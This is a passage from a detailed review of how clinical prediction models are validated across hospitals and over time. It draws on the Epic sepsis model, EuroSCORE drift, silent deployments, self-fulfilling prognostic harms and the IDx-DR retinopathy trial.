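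Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested this possibility directly in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They scored the same Epic model three times on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 4.9% of them with sepsis, each time discarding more of the model's later predictions.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
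| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Signs of treatment meant an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, one of these came before the patient met the formal criteria. The first version of the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor already suspected sepsis. Without such clues, it ranked patients no better than chance, and its alerts were right about as often as random picks from all the stays would have been.

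Early predictions are also based on less data. The typical patient with sepsis had 22 orders on record when treatment began and 79 by the time the criteria were met. Kamran and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by building a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about what doctors had ordered. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. A lack of data may therefore explain much of the Epic model's fall from 0.62 to 0.47, and reliance on clinicians' suspicions may explain some of the rest.

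Epic replied that at other hospitals the model had cut the odds of death from sepsis by 44% and got antibiotics to patients about 40 minutes sooner, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. The 44% figure comes from a before-and-after comparison that identified sepsis by billing codes, and Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, consider its potential for bias high. The figure also measures patients' outcomes, which can change for reasons other than the accuracy of the alerts.

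Kamran's third row matters most for a system that will act alone, because an autonomous system that starts treatment has to decide before any clinician has ordered anything. Records made under human care reflect clinicians' decisions, and a model that relies on signs of those decisions loses part of its input when clinicians are no longer making them.

### The same model in other hospitals

The model may have performed worse at Michigan than it would elsewhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside evaluations of the first version found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The 0.47 matches the result of Kamran's strictest test, so the range partly reflects how researchers tested the model, as well as where they tested it.

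University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study that used the same method to test the model at nine hospitals, covering more than 800,000 patient encounters between January 2020 and June 2022. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients who had several illnesses and more patients with cancer. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from the other medical problems of very sick patients, and that such models may be most useful in hospitals with milder cases. Nine hospitals are too few to show which of these factors lowers performance, since they tend to occur together, but it is a practical problem that the model was least reliable where sepsis was most common.

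### Epic's revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022, which replaced the single formula with a large set of decision trees. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reported from company documents that Epic had adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset and now advised hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 encounters in four US health systems, each of which had first fine-tuned it on local records. To compare the systems, they set each one's threshold at the score that caught 60% of cases.

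| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients without sepsis who set off an alert | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Alerts that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version outperformed the old one in every system and on every measure. The old version was still running in the background on the same patients, and its AUC was between 0.65 and 0.84. At Michigan, the new version would send alerts in about 19% of encounters, close to the 18% in the 2021 study, but would catch 60% of sepsis cases, compared with a third for the old version in that study. The two studies defined sepsis differently, so this comparison is rough.

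The new version also does better on Kamran's test. Dutta and colleagues trained a copy on about 250,000 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a system of nine hospitals, and ran it on 198,494 later encounters while hiding the scores from clinicians. Its AUC changed little or not at all when they counted only predictions made before doctors ordered antibiotics or blood cultures. The only large drop, from 0.89 to 0.75 under the Sepsis-3 definition, came when they counted only predictions made before doctors ordered a lactate test.

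Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against relying on the model's scores for them. At Michigan this removed 30% of all sepsis cases, so catching 60% of the rest means catching 42 of every 100 cases overall. Dutta and colleagues also warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. At every threshold they tried, at most half the alerts were correct.

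The definition of sepsis also matters. Using the same scores and patients, Dutta and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.94 under Medicare's definition, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under the CDC's. Two-thirds of their encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and most of those patients were easy to rank below someone with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75, so a vendor could accurately quote 0.94 and a critic 0.75 for the same model.

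### Why a range across sites matters more than an average

Van Calster and colleagues argue that no prediction model is simply "validated", because patients and the ways of measuring them vary from place to place and change over time. One external validation shows only how a model performed in one setting at one time. They also object to pass marks such as an AUC above 0.7 or 0.8, which have no scientific basis. The revised Epic model would meet both thresholds at Michigan, even though 87% of its alerts there were wrong.

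Van Calster and colleagues partly accept the objection that this standard is impossible to meet because no amount of testing covers the next hospital. They would find good results from tens of varied sites "important and reassuring", but they insist that a new location could still differ. Their argument shows that a favourable result is evidence about the places and times that produced it, not that most models fail when they move. A one-time approval extends that result to every hospital that later buys the product, so an approval that required a local test before each new use would fit the evidence better.

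Local training makes a single approval even harder to justify. The four health systems in Wong's study each ran a differently fitted copy of the revised model, and the authors acknowledge that they cannot judge the version Epic ships before fine-tuning. A regulator that approved the model on this evidence would in effect be approving a procedure for making models. It also could not approve a single threshold, because a score of 37 catches 60% of cases at Emory, while staff at Michigan have to act on a score of 14 to catch the same share.

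A model's average performance can hide large differences between sites. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of one model of death from COVID-19 in hospital on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Its average AUC was 0.77, with a 95% prediction interval, which estimates the range for a new site, of 0.63 to 0.87. Calibration varied much more. The ratio of observed to predicted deaths averaged 0.65, with a prediction interval of 0.23 to 1.89. Where the model predicts 100 deaths, one hospital might have 23 and another 189. Lowering every hospital's predictions to match the average ratio would worsen the underestimate at the second hospital, so each hospital needs its own recalibration.

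A prediction interval differs from a confidence interval, which expresses uncertainty about the average. Testing more patients at the same sites narrows the confidence interval but leaves the real differences between hospitals as large as before. Learning about those differences requires testing at more sites. If four hospitals are tested and they are a fair sample of those that will use the model, there is a one in five chance that the model will do worse at the next hospital than at any of the four. Reducing that chance to one in 20 requires testing 19 hospitals. Real samples are rarely fair, because the hospitals that take part in such studies tend to have research staff. Some journals require an external validation with every new model, and Van Calster and colleagues fear that this encourages developers to publish only the setting where the result was good.

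### How many patients a validation needs

Under the older rule of thumb, a validation study needs at least 100 patients with the outcome and at least 100 without it, though some versions set the minimum at 200. Many studies don't reach even 100. In *Predicting short- to medium-term care home admission risk in older adults*, a review of externally validated models, seven of nine validation studies had fewer than 100 admissions.

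Richard Riley and colleagues proposed a more exact method in 2021, which Dutta and colleagues used to plan their study. Researchers first decide how precisely they need to know each measure, such as the AUC or the calibration slope, then work out the number of patients each requires and take the largest. The calculation is simplest for the ratio of observed to predicted cases. If φ is the share of patients with the outcome, then

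standard error of ln(observed/predicted) ≈ √((1 − φ) / number of patients with the outcome)

Suppose 5% of a hospital's patients develop sepsis, and a model predicts the total number of cases exactly. With 100 cases among 2,000 patients, the standard error is √(0.95/100), or 0.097, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.83 to 1.21. A hospital that followed the old rule could not tell this model from one that predicts a fifth too many cases or a sixth too few. Narrowing the interval to between 0.90 and 1.11 takes about 330 cases, or 6,600 patients.

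A large hospital could collect that sample in a few months. A small one with 2,000 admissions a year would need more than three years, and by then the first patients in the sample might no longer resemble the last. It could pool its records with those of similar hospitals, but averaging across them could hide the differences it was looking for.

The number applies separately to each group the hospital wants an answer for. Women made up about 6% of the veterans in DeepMind's kidney data. If a similar population had an outcome rate of 5%, a test would need more than 100,000 patients to be precise enough for women alone.

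## Temporal validation: testing a model on later data

Temporal validation tests an unchanged model on data collected after its training data, usually at the same hospital. Van Calster and colleagues write that every prediction model has an expiry date, which its developers seldom state. Tests on later data can show whether a model has passed that date or, if its performance is declining steadily, roughly when it will.

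### Freezing a model and testing it forward

Developers choose a cut-off date and train the model only on records from before that date. They then freeze the whole system, including the predictors, their weights, the rules for missing values and the alert threshold. They run the frozen model on each later year separately, because a combined result would hide a trend. They plot the AUC and the calibration for each year in separate graphs, since one can stay level while the other declines.

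*EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* (Guo, Steinberg and colleagues, 2023) used this design on records from Stanford's hospitals. The researchers trained models on adults admitted from 2009 to 2012 to predict four outcomes, including death in hospital, and tested them on admissions up to 2021. They also trained a new model on each later year. If an old model's AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.75 and a new model also reached only 0.75, that year's patients would be harder to rank by risk, and an update wouldn't help. If the new model reached 0.80, the old one would be out of date.

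### Why a random split hides drift

Many developers pool several years of records and hold out a random part for testing. Every year appears in both parts, so the test never includes a period that is new to the model. Suppose an outcome becomes steadily rarer over five years, falling from 8% of patients to 4%. A model fitted to a random part of these records predicts an average risk of 6%, which matches the rate in the held-out part, so the model looks well calibrated. But the hospital will use the model in the sixth year, when the rate is 4% or lower, and the model will predict at least three cases for every two that occur.

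*Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) compared random splits with splits by year in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care patients at a Boston hospital from 2001 to 2012. To protect privacy, the database shifts each patient's dates by a random amount, so most researchers who use it cannot sort patients by year. Nestor's team obtained the real years for 21,877 stays and predicted death in intensive care from the first 24 hours of data. With a random split, a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) had an AUC of 0.82. When the team trained it on earlier years and tested it on the next one, the AUC averaged 0.76 and varied much more, with a standard deviation of 0.13 between years, against 0.02 between random splits.

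Information from the future can leak into a model even when developers split the data by date. A patient admitted in 2012 and again in 2018 may appear in both the training and test data, so Guo and colleagues kept their test patients out of the first stage of training. Developers may also adjust a model's settings after seeing its results on the later years, and those years are then no longer a fair test.

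A third kind of leak comes from predictors that staff record only after the event has begun. Nestor's team left at least 12 hours between the data and the outcome to prevent this. Guo's team excluded patients who had moved to intensive care on their first day, because the model made its prediction at the end of that day. A similar leak improved the Epic sepsis model's results when evaluators counted scores from after treatment had started. Leaks like these raise a model's test results by using information that it won't have in live use.

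### Calibration usually declines before ranking

The best-known study of gradual drift also used the records of US veterans. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models from 2003 hospital admissions and tested each on admissions from the following nine years. The AUCs stayed at roughly 0.75, but the share of patients who developed kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, and all seven models increasingly overestimated risk. A model that kept predicting the 2003 average would by the end have predicted five cases for every four that occurred.

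The overestimate grew over time in the regression models but stayed small in the random forest and the neural network. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017), a thesis on the same project, also covers models that predict death within 30 days. Among those models, a regression with a penalty that keeps its weights small drifted about as little as the random forest, so the larger drift was not due to regression as such.

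Logistic regression did better on other data. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* (Alabi, Akinpeloye and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of readmissions to 38 Japanese hospitals that built models on data from 2015–2017 and tested them on data from 2018–2019. Logistic regression kept a calibration slope close to its target of 1, while the tree-based models had slopes between 0.88 and 0.93, meaning that their predicted risks were somewhat too extreme. The two studies partly measured different things, since a model can have the right slope and still overestimate everyone's risk. Neither study supports choosing a method and assuming that its performance will last.

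Drift has affected EuroSCORE, a score hospitals rely on to estimate a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, EuroSCORE predicted a death rate of 5.6% and the actual rate was 4.1%. By the end, it predicted 7.6% and the actual rate was 2.8%. The predictions rose because patients were older and more of them had had a recent heart attack, while better care made operations safer. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, with no systematic decline.

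*Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* notes that such scores help decide who is offered surgery and how hospitals compare. An overestimate of risk can therefore deny an operation to someone who would benefit, or hide poor care. In the last year of the British and Irish data, a hospital with an average mix of patients and twice the average death rate would have seen 5.6% of its patients die. EuroSCORE predicted 7.6%, so the hospital would have appeared safer than expected.

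A successor, EuroSCORE II, also overestimated risk. *Dynamics in cardiac surgery* (2023) tested it on 103,404 operations in the Netherlands from 2013 to 2019. Across three-month intervals, its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.89, but the ratio of actual to predicted deaths was between 0.50 and 0.95. Lowering every prediction by the same proportion may not be enough to correct such scores. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery*, found that the extra risk of urgent surgery stayed fairly stable, while factors such as poor function of the heart's main pumping chamber came to add less risk than they did in the original score.

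### A change of record system

Drift can also happen overnight. The Boston hospital in Nestor's study replaced its record software in 2008. The old software stored heart rate as item 211 and the new software stored it as item 220045, so a model trained on the old codes no longer received the measurement. The researchers compared models that used the 181 raw codes with models that used 68 clinical categories, which experts had defined so that both heart-rate codes fell into the same category. The table includes two neural networks designed for sequential data, LSTM and GRU-D.

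| Model | Average AUC, raw codes | Average AUC, clinical categories | Largest drop, raw codes | Largest drop, clinical categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The drops occurred even though the researchers retrained every model each year on all earlier records. Most of the raw-code models did not recover quickly after 2008, perhaps because the old codes still dominated their training data. Only GRU-D began to recover, after about two years of records in the new format. The clinical categories worked much better, but experts had to define them by hand for this database, and another hospital would have to repeat the work.

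Changes to national coding rules can have a similar effect. In October 2015, US hospitals switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10, the next version of the international diagnosis codes. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* reports that its models' performance had declined only slightly before the switch and then fell significantly.

### Sepsis alerts in the first weeks of COVID-19

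The pandemic changed hospitals' patient populations within weeks. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from the Epic sepsis model at a threshold of 6, with at most one alert per patient per day. They compared the three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the three weeks after. The number of patients in the hospitals fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, while daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

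Part of this increase occurred because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. If the hospitals had lost only patients who set off no alerts, the share would have risen to 14% (953 of 6,634). The rest of the increase came from 410 additional alerts a day.

The University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses had reported too many alerts. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) call the alerts spurious and attribute them to a change in the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis during the pandemic. A coauthor chaired the hospital committee that made the decision. Wong's team counted the alerts but did not measure their accuracy, so the count cannot show whether this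 explanation is correct.

Many COVID-19 patients were dangerously ill, so an alert could correctly flag that a patient was deteriorating but give the wrong reason. A nurse who answered it could see that the patient had COVID-19, while software that treated every alert as bacterial sepsis would have ordered antibiotics for a viral disease. The hospital also learned of the problem from the nurses who received the alerts. Without them, it would have needed another way to detect drift in live use.

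### What later data reveal about gradual and sudden change

Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) designed their study, *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, to separate gradual changes in performance from the sudden effects of the pandemic. The US veterans' health system uses the algorithm to estimate the chance that each of more than five million veterans will be admitted to hospital or die within 90 days. The researchers recalculated scores for each December with the original weights. They found no significant drift on any of six measures between 2016 and 2018. Between 2016 and 2020, the positive predictive value among the tenth of veterans with the highest scores fell from 18.3% to 14.3%.

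The outcome became rarer, dropping from 3.8% of veterans to 3.0%, which could explain most of that fall even if the algorithm ranked people as well as before. With the 2016 sensitivity and specificity, this change alone would reduce the positive predictive value to about 15%. This may be why retraining the algorithm without the predictors that had changed most did not reduce the drift.

The timing of the drop is also less clear than the study's design suggests. In the study's yearly counts, the largest single-year drop in positive predictive value was from 18.4% for the 2018 scores to 15.7% for the 2019 scores. This drop falls between the two periods the researchers compared, 2016 to 2018 and 2019 to 2020. The 90 days after the December 2019 scores ended in March 2020, so the pandemic affected only the last weeks of that window, and something else may have contributed to the drop.

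For gradual change, temporal validation can give a rate of decline, which a hospital can use to plan updates. Over about ten years, EuroSCORE went from predicting 1.4 deaths for each actual death to predicting 2.7, so the ratio of predicted to actual deaths grew by 7% or 8% a year. A hospital that recalibrated the score and tolerated an overestimate of at most 10% would have to recalibrate again in less than a year and a half. This assumes that the trend continues, but drift often speeds up and slows down. Davis and colleagues therefore recommend updating in response to rapid drift as well as on a fixed schedule.

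Developers can use old records to test how badly a model performs after a particular kind of sudden change. They train it on data from before a known break, such as the 2008 software change or the start of the pandemic, and test it on the data that followed. Some breaks are predictable. A hospital, for example, knows in advance when it will install new record software. Finlayson and colleagues advise checking before the change that each variable will still reach the model correctly, and watching the model's inputs and outputs closely afterwards.

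Temporal validation cannot show when the next break in the data will come or what form it will take, and a stable record is weak evidence that none is near. Suppose breaks occur at random with the same probability each year. Nine years without a break would then rule out, at 95% confidence, only yearly probabilities above 28%. Adding patients does not lower this limit, because it depends on the number of years. Adding hospitals may not help much either, because one event can affect them all. The 24 hospitals in Wong's study had different patients and staff, but the pandemic reached all of them within weeks.

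*Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that tries to prepare a model for changes that have not happened yet. The method fits a separate model to each past period and one to current data. It treats weighted averages of these models as possible futures, discards those that perform badly on current patients, and chooses the final model that does best in the worst remaining case. On suicide-risk records from a Boston health system between 2005 and 2021, a period that includes the change of diagnosis codes and the pandemic, it lost less performance per year than the alternatives. The method protects only against futures that resemble a mixture of the past and the present. For example, if heart rate is later recorded under a code that none of the fitted models used, no average of those models has a weight for it.

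### Stable models and the limits of updating

Some models continue to perform well on later data. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* reports no significant change over the years in the AUCs of models for kidney injury, sepsis and delirium at several hospitals. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, but not enough to affect the models' usefulness for decisions. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* describes an intensive care model whose AUC stayed above 0.80 on data from a later period and from another place. In Nestor's study, the AUC of logistic regression with clinical categories never fell more than 0.01 below its first-year value, even through the change of software.

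Other models have failed on later data, and there are too few tests to say which result is typical. Lee and colleagues found two studies of lung complications after surgery that followed new patients forward in time, and both models performed substantially worse on those patients. The results above do suggest that how long a model stays accurate depends on the task and on how the hospital records its predictors, so a hospital cannot infer how long one model will last from how long another did.

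Frequent updating is a possible remedy, but it has drawbacks and does not always work. Xiong and colleagues consider it rarely feasible, because experts must label new cases and regulators may have to review each new version. Annual retraining did not fix most of the raw-code models in Boston. Training only on the most recent year keeps the data current but leaves fewer patients to learn from, which increases the risk of overfitting.

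An update can even harm patients if the model has already changed their care. Van Calster and colleagues explain that when a model leads to effective treatment, some of the events it predicted no longer happen. In an invented example, a model correctly predicts a 25% risk of a complication for each of 100 patients, and the care that follows its alerts prevents 16 of the 25 expected cases. The recorded rate is now 9%. If the hospital recalibrates the model to match, these patients fall below a 10% alert threshold, stop receiving the extra care and return to their original risk. Documented cases of failed updates, like those in Boston, are easier to find than documented cases of harm. The same effect can make temporal validation misleading once a model is in use, because a model whose alerts prevent illness will appear to overestimate risk.

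### Foundation models and language models

The performance of larger models trained on broader data may decline more slowly over time. Guo and colleagues trained networks on the records of up to 1.8 million Stanford patients to predict the next day's medical codes, then froze them and used their output as the input to simple regressions. On tasks where performance declined, the AUC of the best-performing type of network fell by an average of 3% after five to nine years, compared with 7% for a regression on counts of past diagnoses, drugs and tests. Training on more records further improved performance in the latest years, but the researchers acknowledge that the larger training sets also included more recent patients, which may account for part of that improvement.

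More recent results are mixed. *Exploring Accurate and Transparent Domain Adaptation in Predictive Healthcare* (2026) trained neural networks on patients from 2012 to 2021 and tested them on later patients. These networks performed substantially worse than networks trained on the later patients, though methods for adapting to new data recovered part of the loss. *Large Language Models for Heterogeneous Data Mining in Liver Disease* (2026) added features from language models to a conventional classifier, trained it on cases from 2010 to 2019 and tested it once on cases from 2020 to 2025. On a task with three diagnoses, the classifier's F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, was at least 0.852 with the language models and 0.799 without them.

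The liver study froze the classifier at 2019 but not the language models. One of them, Qwen3, came out in 2025, so its training text may include medical knowledge from the test years. The same problem affects *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), which introduces a test of 1,000 hospital cases drawn equally from four periods. The test can show whether a language model handles the practices of different periods. But a current model's training text may include material written after all four periods, so good results would not show how the model will handle practices that emerge after its training.

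*Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) describes tests of eight language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, on medical questions whose accepted answer had been revised. Accuracy fell sharply, and the models often gave the outdated answer because older literature dominated their training text. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 date from 2024, and newer models may do better on the same questions. But the problem could recur with each new revision, since the literature supporting the old answer is always larger at first. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports a similar pattern outside medicine, where general-purpose language models do worse the further the test year is from the training year.

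Temporal validation starts with freezing the model, which a hospital may be unable to do with a language model that a company hosts on its own servers. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) cites a study that gave GPT-4 the same radiology exam twice, several months apart, and found that 25.5% of its answers had changed. Some of the difference may be chance, because such models can answer the same question differently on the same day. But if the company also replaced the model between tests, the hospital's earlier results apply to a system it no longer uses.

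## From accurate predictions to benefit for patients

External and temporal validation measure how well a model predicts. A hospital that uses the model also assumes that people or software will act well on its predictions and that patients will do better as a result. Model A, from the table of 1,000 invented patients, sets off an alert for 25 of the 50 patients with sepsis. Suppose doctors are already treating ten of the 25, staff respond in time to ten of the other 15, and earlier treatment saves one of those ten. The alerts then prevent one death per 1,000 patients, and staff deal with 75 false alarms. If staff stop responding because most alerts are false, the alerts prevent no deaths, even though the model's AUC is still 0.79.

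Accurate predictions don't always lead to good decisions. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes chatbots that identified medical problems with 95% accuracy when researchers tested them alone. When volunteers used the same kind of chatbot to assess a medical problem, the results were worse than with a Google search because of how the volunteers asked their questions.

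### What each kind of study can show

| Study | What happens | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | The model runs on past records | It predicts well | Whether the data arrive in time on a live ward |
| Silent deployment | The model runs on live cases and nobody giving care sees its output | It predicts well on live data | Whether anyone acts well on it |
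| Small live study | A few clinics use the output | Staff or software can act on it | Whether patients do better |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides which patients, clinicians or hospitals get the system | Patients do better, or don't | Other places and later versions |

Evidence gets scarcer further down the table. *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice* (Deng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of nearly 250,000 publications on new clinical prediction models by 2024. A review of 10,462 algorithms found external validation for fewer than 1%, another review found 86 randomised trials of clinical AI, and a third found 56 prediction models in use. The reviews had different scopes, so their counts don't follow a single group of models from one stage to the next, but they all suggest that few models are tested or used after they are developed.

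### Silent deployment

In a silent deployment, a frozen model runs on live data where it is meant to be used, but the people giving care do not see its output. *STEP* (2026) describes software for running silent deployments on images of tissue samples, and cites a review that found 75 silent deployments in 16 countries. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* reports that researchers have no common guidelines for these tests.

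Live data differ from stored records in their timing. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) points out that hours can pass between taking a blood sample, producing the result and showing it in the record. A retrospective test that treats the result as available at the sampling time gives the model information it would not yet have had. In a silent deployment, the model receives the result only once it is available.

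For a system meant to act alone, the hospital can also record what it would have done. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) proposes logging how often the proposed care differed from the clinicians' decisions, as well as delays, missing data and the cases the software passed to a person. Suppose a system proposes a dose for each of 1,000 patients, and 60 of those doses differ from the clinician's. Specialists who judge those 60 cases without knowing which dose came from the software can estimate how often it would have done harm. They would also need to check some of the other 940, since the software and the clinician may have made the same mistake.

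Clinicians' decisions are an imperfect standard. *The silent trial* describes a test of a model for hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney, in which a child's blockage counted as serious if surgeons operated. That decision depends partly on the surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes, so a model can score well by predicting what surgeons do rather than how serious the blockage is.

The clinicians also supply part of the model's input, as Kamran's test of the Epic sepsis model suggested. Yang and colleagues cite a study of about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models that used only administrative data and the care team's activity, without laboratory results, vital signs or notes, performed nearly as well as models built on full records. During a silent deployment the care team works as usual, so the results can overstate how well the software would perform if it later replaced part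 of that team.

Other problems appear only when people start using the output. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Kenya, gave some of its clinicians AI Consult, a tool that uses a language model to check their decisions during a visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that observers sitting with the clinicians found the system was so slow that many of them got feedback too late, a problem that testing before deployment had missed. Penda also adjusted the alert thresholds after clinicians gave feedback, to keep them from tiring of alerts. Xu and colleagues therefore hold that a successful silent deployment does not by itself justify switching a system on.

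### How an accurate model can do harm

Acting on an accurate prediction can make patients worse off, and the model may appear more accurate as a result. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. A cancer centre wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and treats only the patients with good predicted survival. Fast-growing tumours shorten life, but they also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops treating the patients who would have gained most.

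The figures below are invented. They assume 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones, and a model that correctly predicts survival of 70% and 40%, respectively, under the old practice of treating everyone.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Slow-growing: alive at six months | Fast-growing: alive at six months | All | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (before the model) | 70 | 40 | 110 | 0.65 |
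| Slow-growing only (the model's rule) | 70 | 20 | 90 | 0.75 |
| Fast-growing only | 65 | 40 | 105 | 0.63 |

Under the model's rule, 20 more patients die within six months, and the AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because the two groups' outcomes have moved further apart. The opposite rule would spare just as many people the side effects and result in five extra deaths instead of 20, but the model's AUC would be the lowest under this rule. A centre that chose the policy with the highest AUC would therefore choose the worst of the three.

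Calibration would change, since the model predicts 40% survival for patients of whom 20% now survive. Staff could easily misread this as the model overestimating survival and lower its prediction to 20%. The model would then look well calibrated, but the same patients would still be denied treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction has made no useful difference, because treatment either stayed the same or changed only for patients whose outcomes it does not affect.

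Their proofs cover a simple case, with a single yes-or-no feature and an earlier practice of treating everyone or no one. In simulations with ordinary treatment effects, harmful rules could raise the AUC by more than 0.1. How often this happens in hospitals is unknown. Doctors use prognostic scores to avoid overtreating patients with small cell lung cancer, but that is not evidence that the scores have harmed anyone. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a second hypothetical case, about ECMO, a scarce treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If a hospital refuses ECMO to anyone with a predicted survival below 10%, some kinds of patient will never receive it, and the hospital won't find out if the technology improves enough to save them.

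*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests, as a partial remedy, learning from patients whose doctors had no prediction or treated them despite one. Such patients exist only while some doctors ignore the model, so giving software enough autonomy to act on all its predictions removes the evidence that would reveal this kind of error.

Researchers can sometimes use old records to estimate how patients would have fared under a new rule. *AI as an intervention* recommends such an analysis, called off-policy evaluation, before an expensive trial. The records must include similar patients who received different treatments. The cancer centre had given everyone radiotherapy, so its records can't show how patients with fast-growing tumours do without it. Comparing survival before and after the change would help, but other aspects of care may have changed at the same time. Van Amsterdam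 and colleagues consider a cluster randomised trial the best test. In such a trial, researchers randomly choose which clinicians have access to the model and compare their patients' outcomes with those of the other clinicians' patients.

### IDx-DR: a test fixed before autonomy

Some uses need less evidence than that, because earlier research has already shown that the action helps. Screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, is one example. Early treatment prevents much of the loss of sight, yet fewer than half of US patients have their eyes examined as often as recommended. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina and decides without a clinician whether a patient should see an eye specialist. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI system the agency had authorised in any field of medicine.

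The authorisation rested partly on a trial reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). The company that makes IDx-DR paid for the trial, and the FDA gave input on its design. An outside firm locked the software before the trial and kept the results from the company until it ended. Ten primary care sites enrolled 900 patients with diabetes and no known retinopathy. Existing staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider, three-dimensional images of the same eyes, and an independent reading centre graded them without seeing the software's output.

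| | Goal | Level the test had to rule out | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | below 75% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | below 77.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

Both results exceeded their goals, but the trial showed with confidence only that the true sensitivity is above 75%. It could still be 82%, below the 85% goal. Whoever sets an evidence threshold therefore has to specify whether the estimate or the lower end of its interval must pass. With a true sensitivity near 87%, getting the lower end above 85% would have required several times more patients with the disease than the 198 analyzed.

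The trial also reported that 40 patients had no grade from the reading centre. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. The software could not use the photographs of another 33 patients, ten of whom had the disease. A nearly identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the lower sensitivity in the trial partly to photographs taken by ordinary staff and partly to a stricter standard of comparison, which could detect swelling that the software's flat images don't show.

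Of the 581 patients the software cleared, 25 (4%) had retinopathy that called for a referral. The software caught all 16 patients with the most advanced form. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists examining the eye directly found between 33% and 73% of cases by the same standard, so the software could miss some cases and still improve on existing care.

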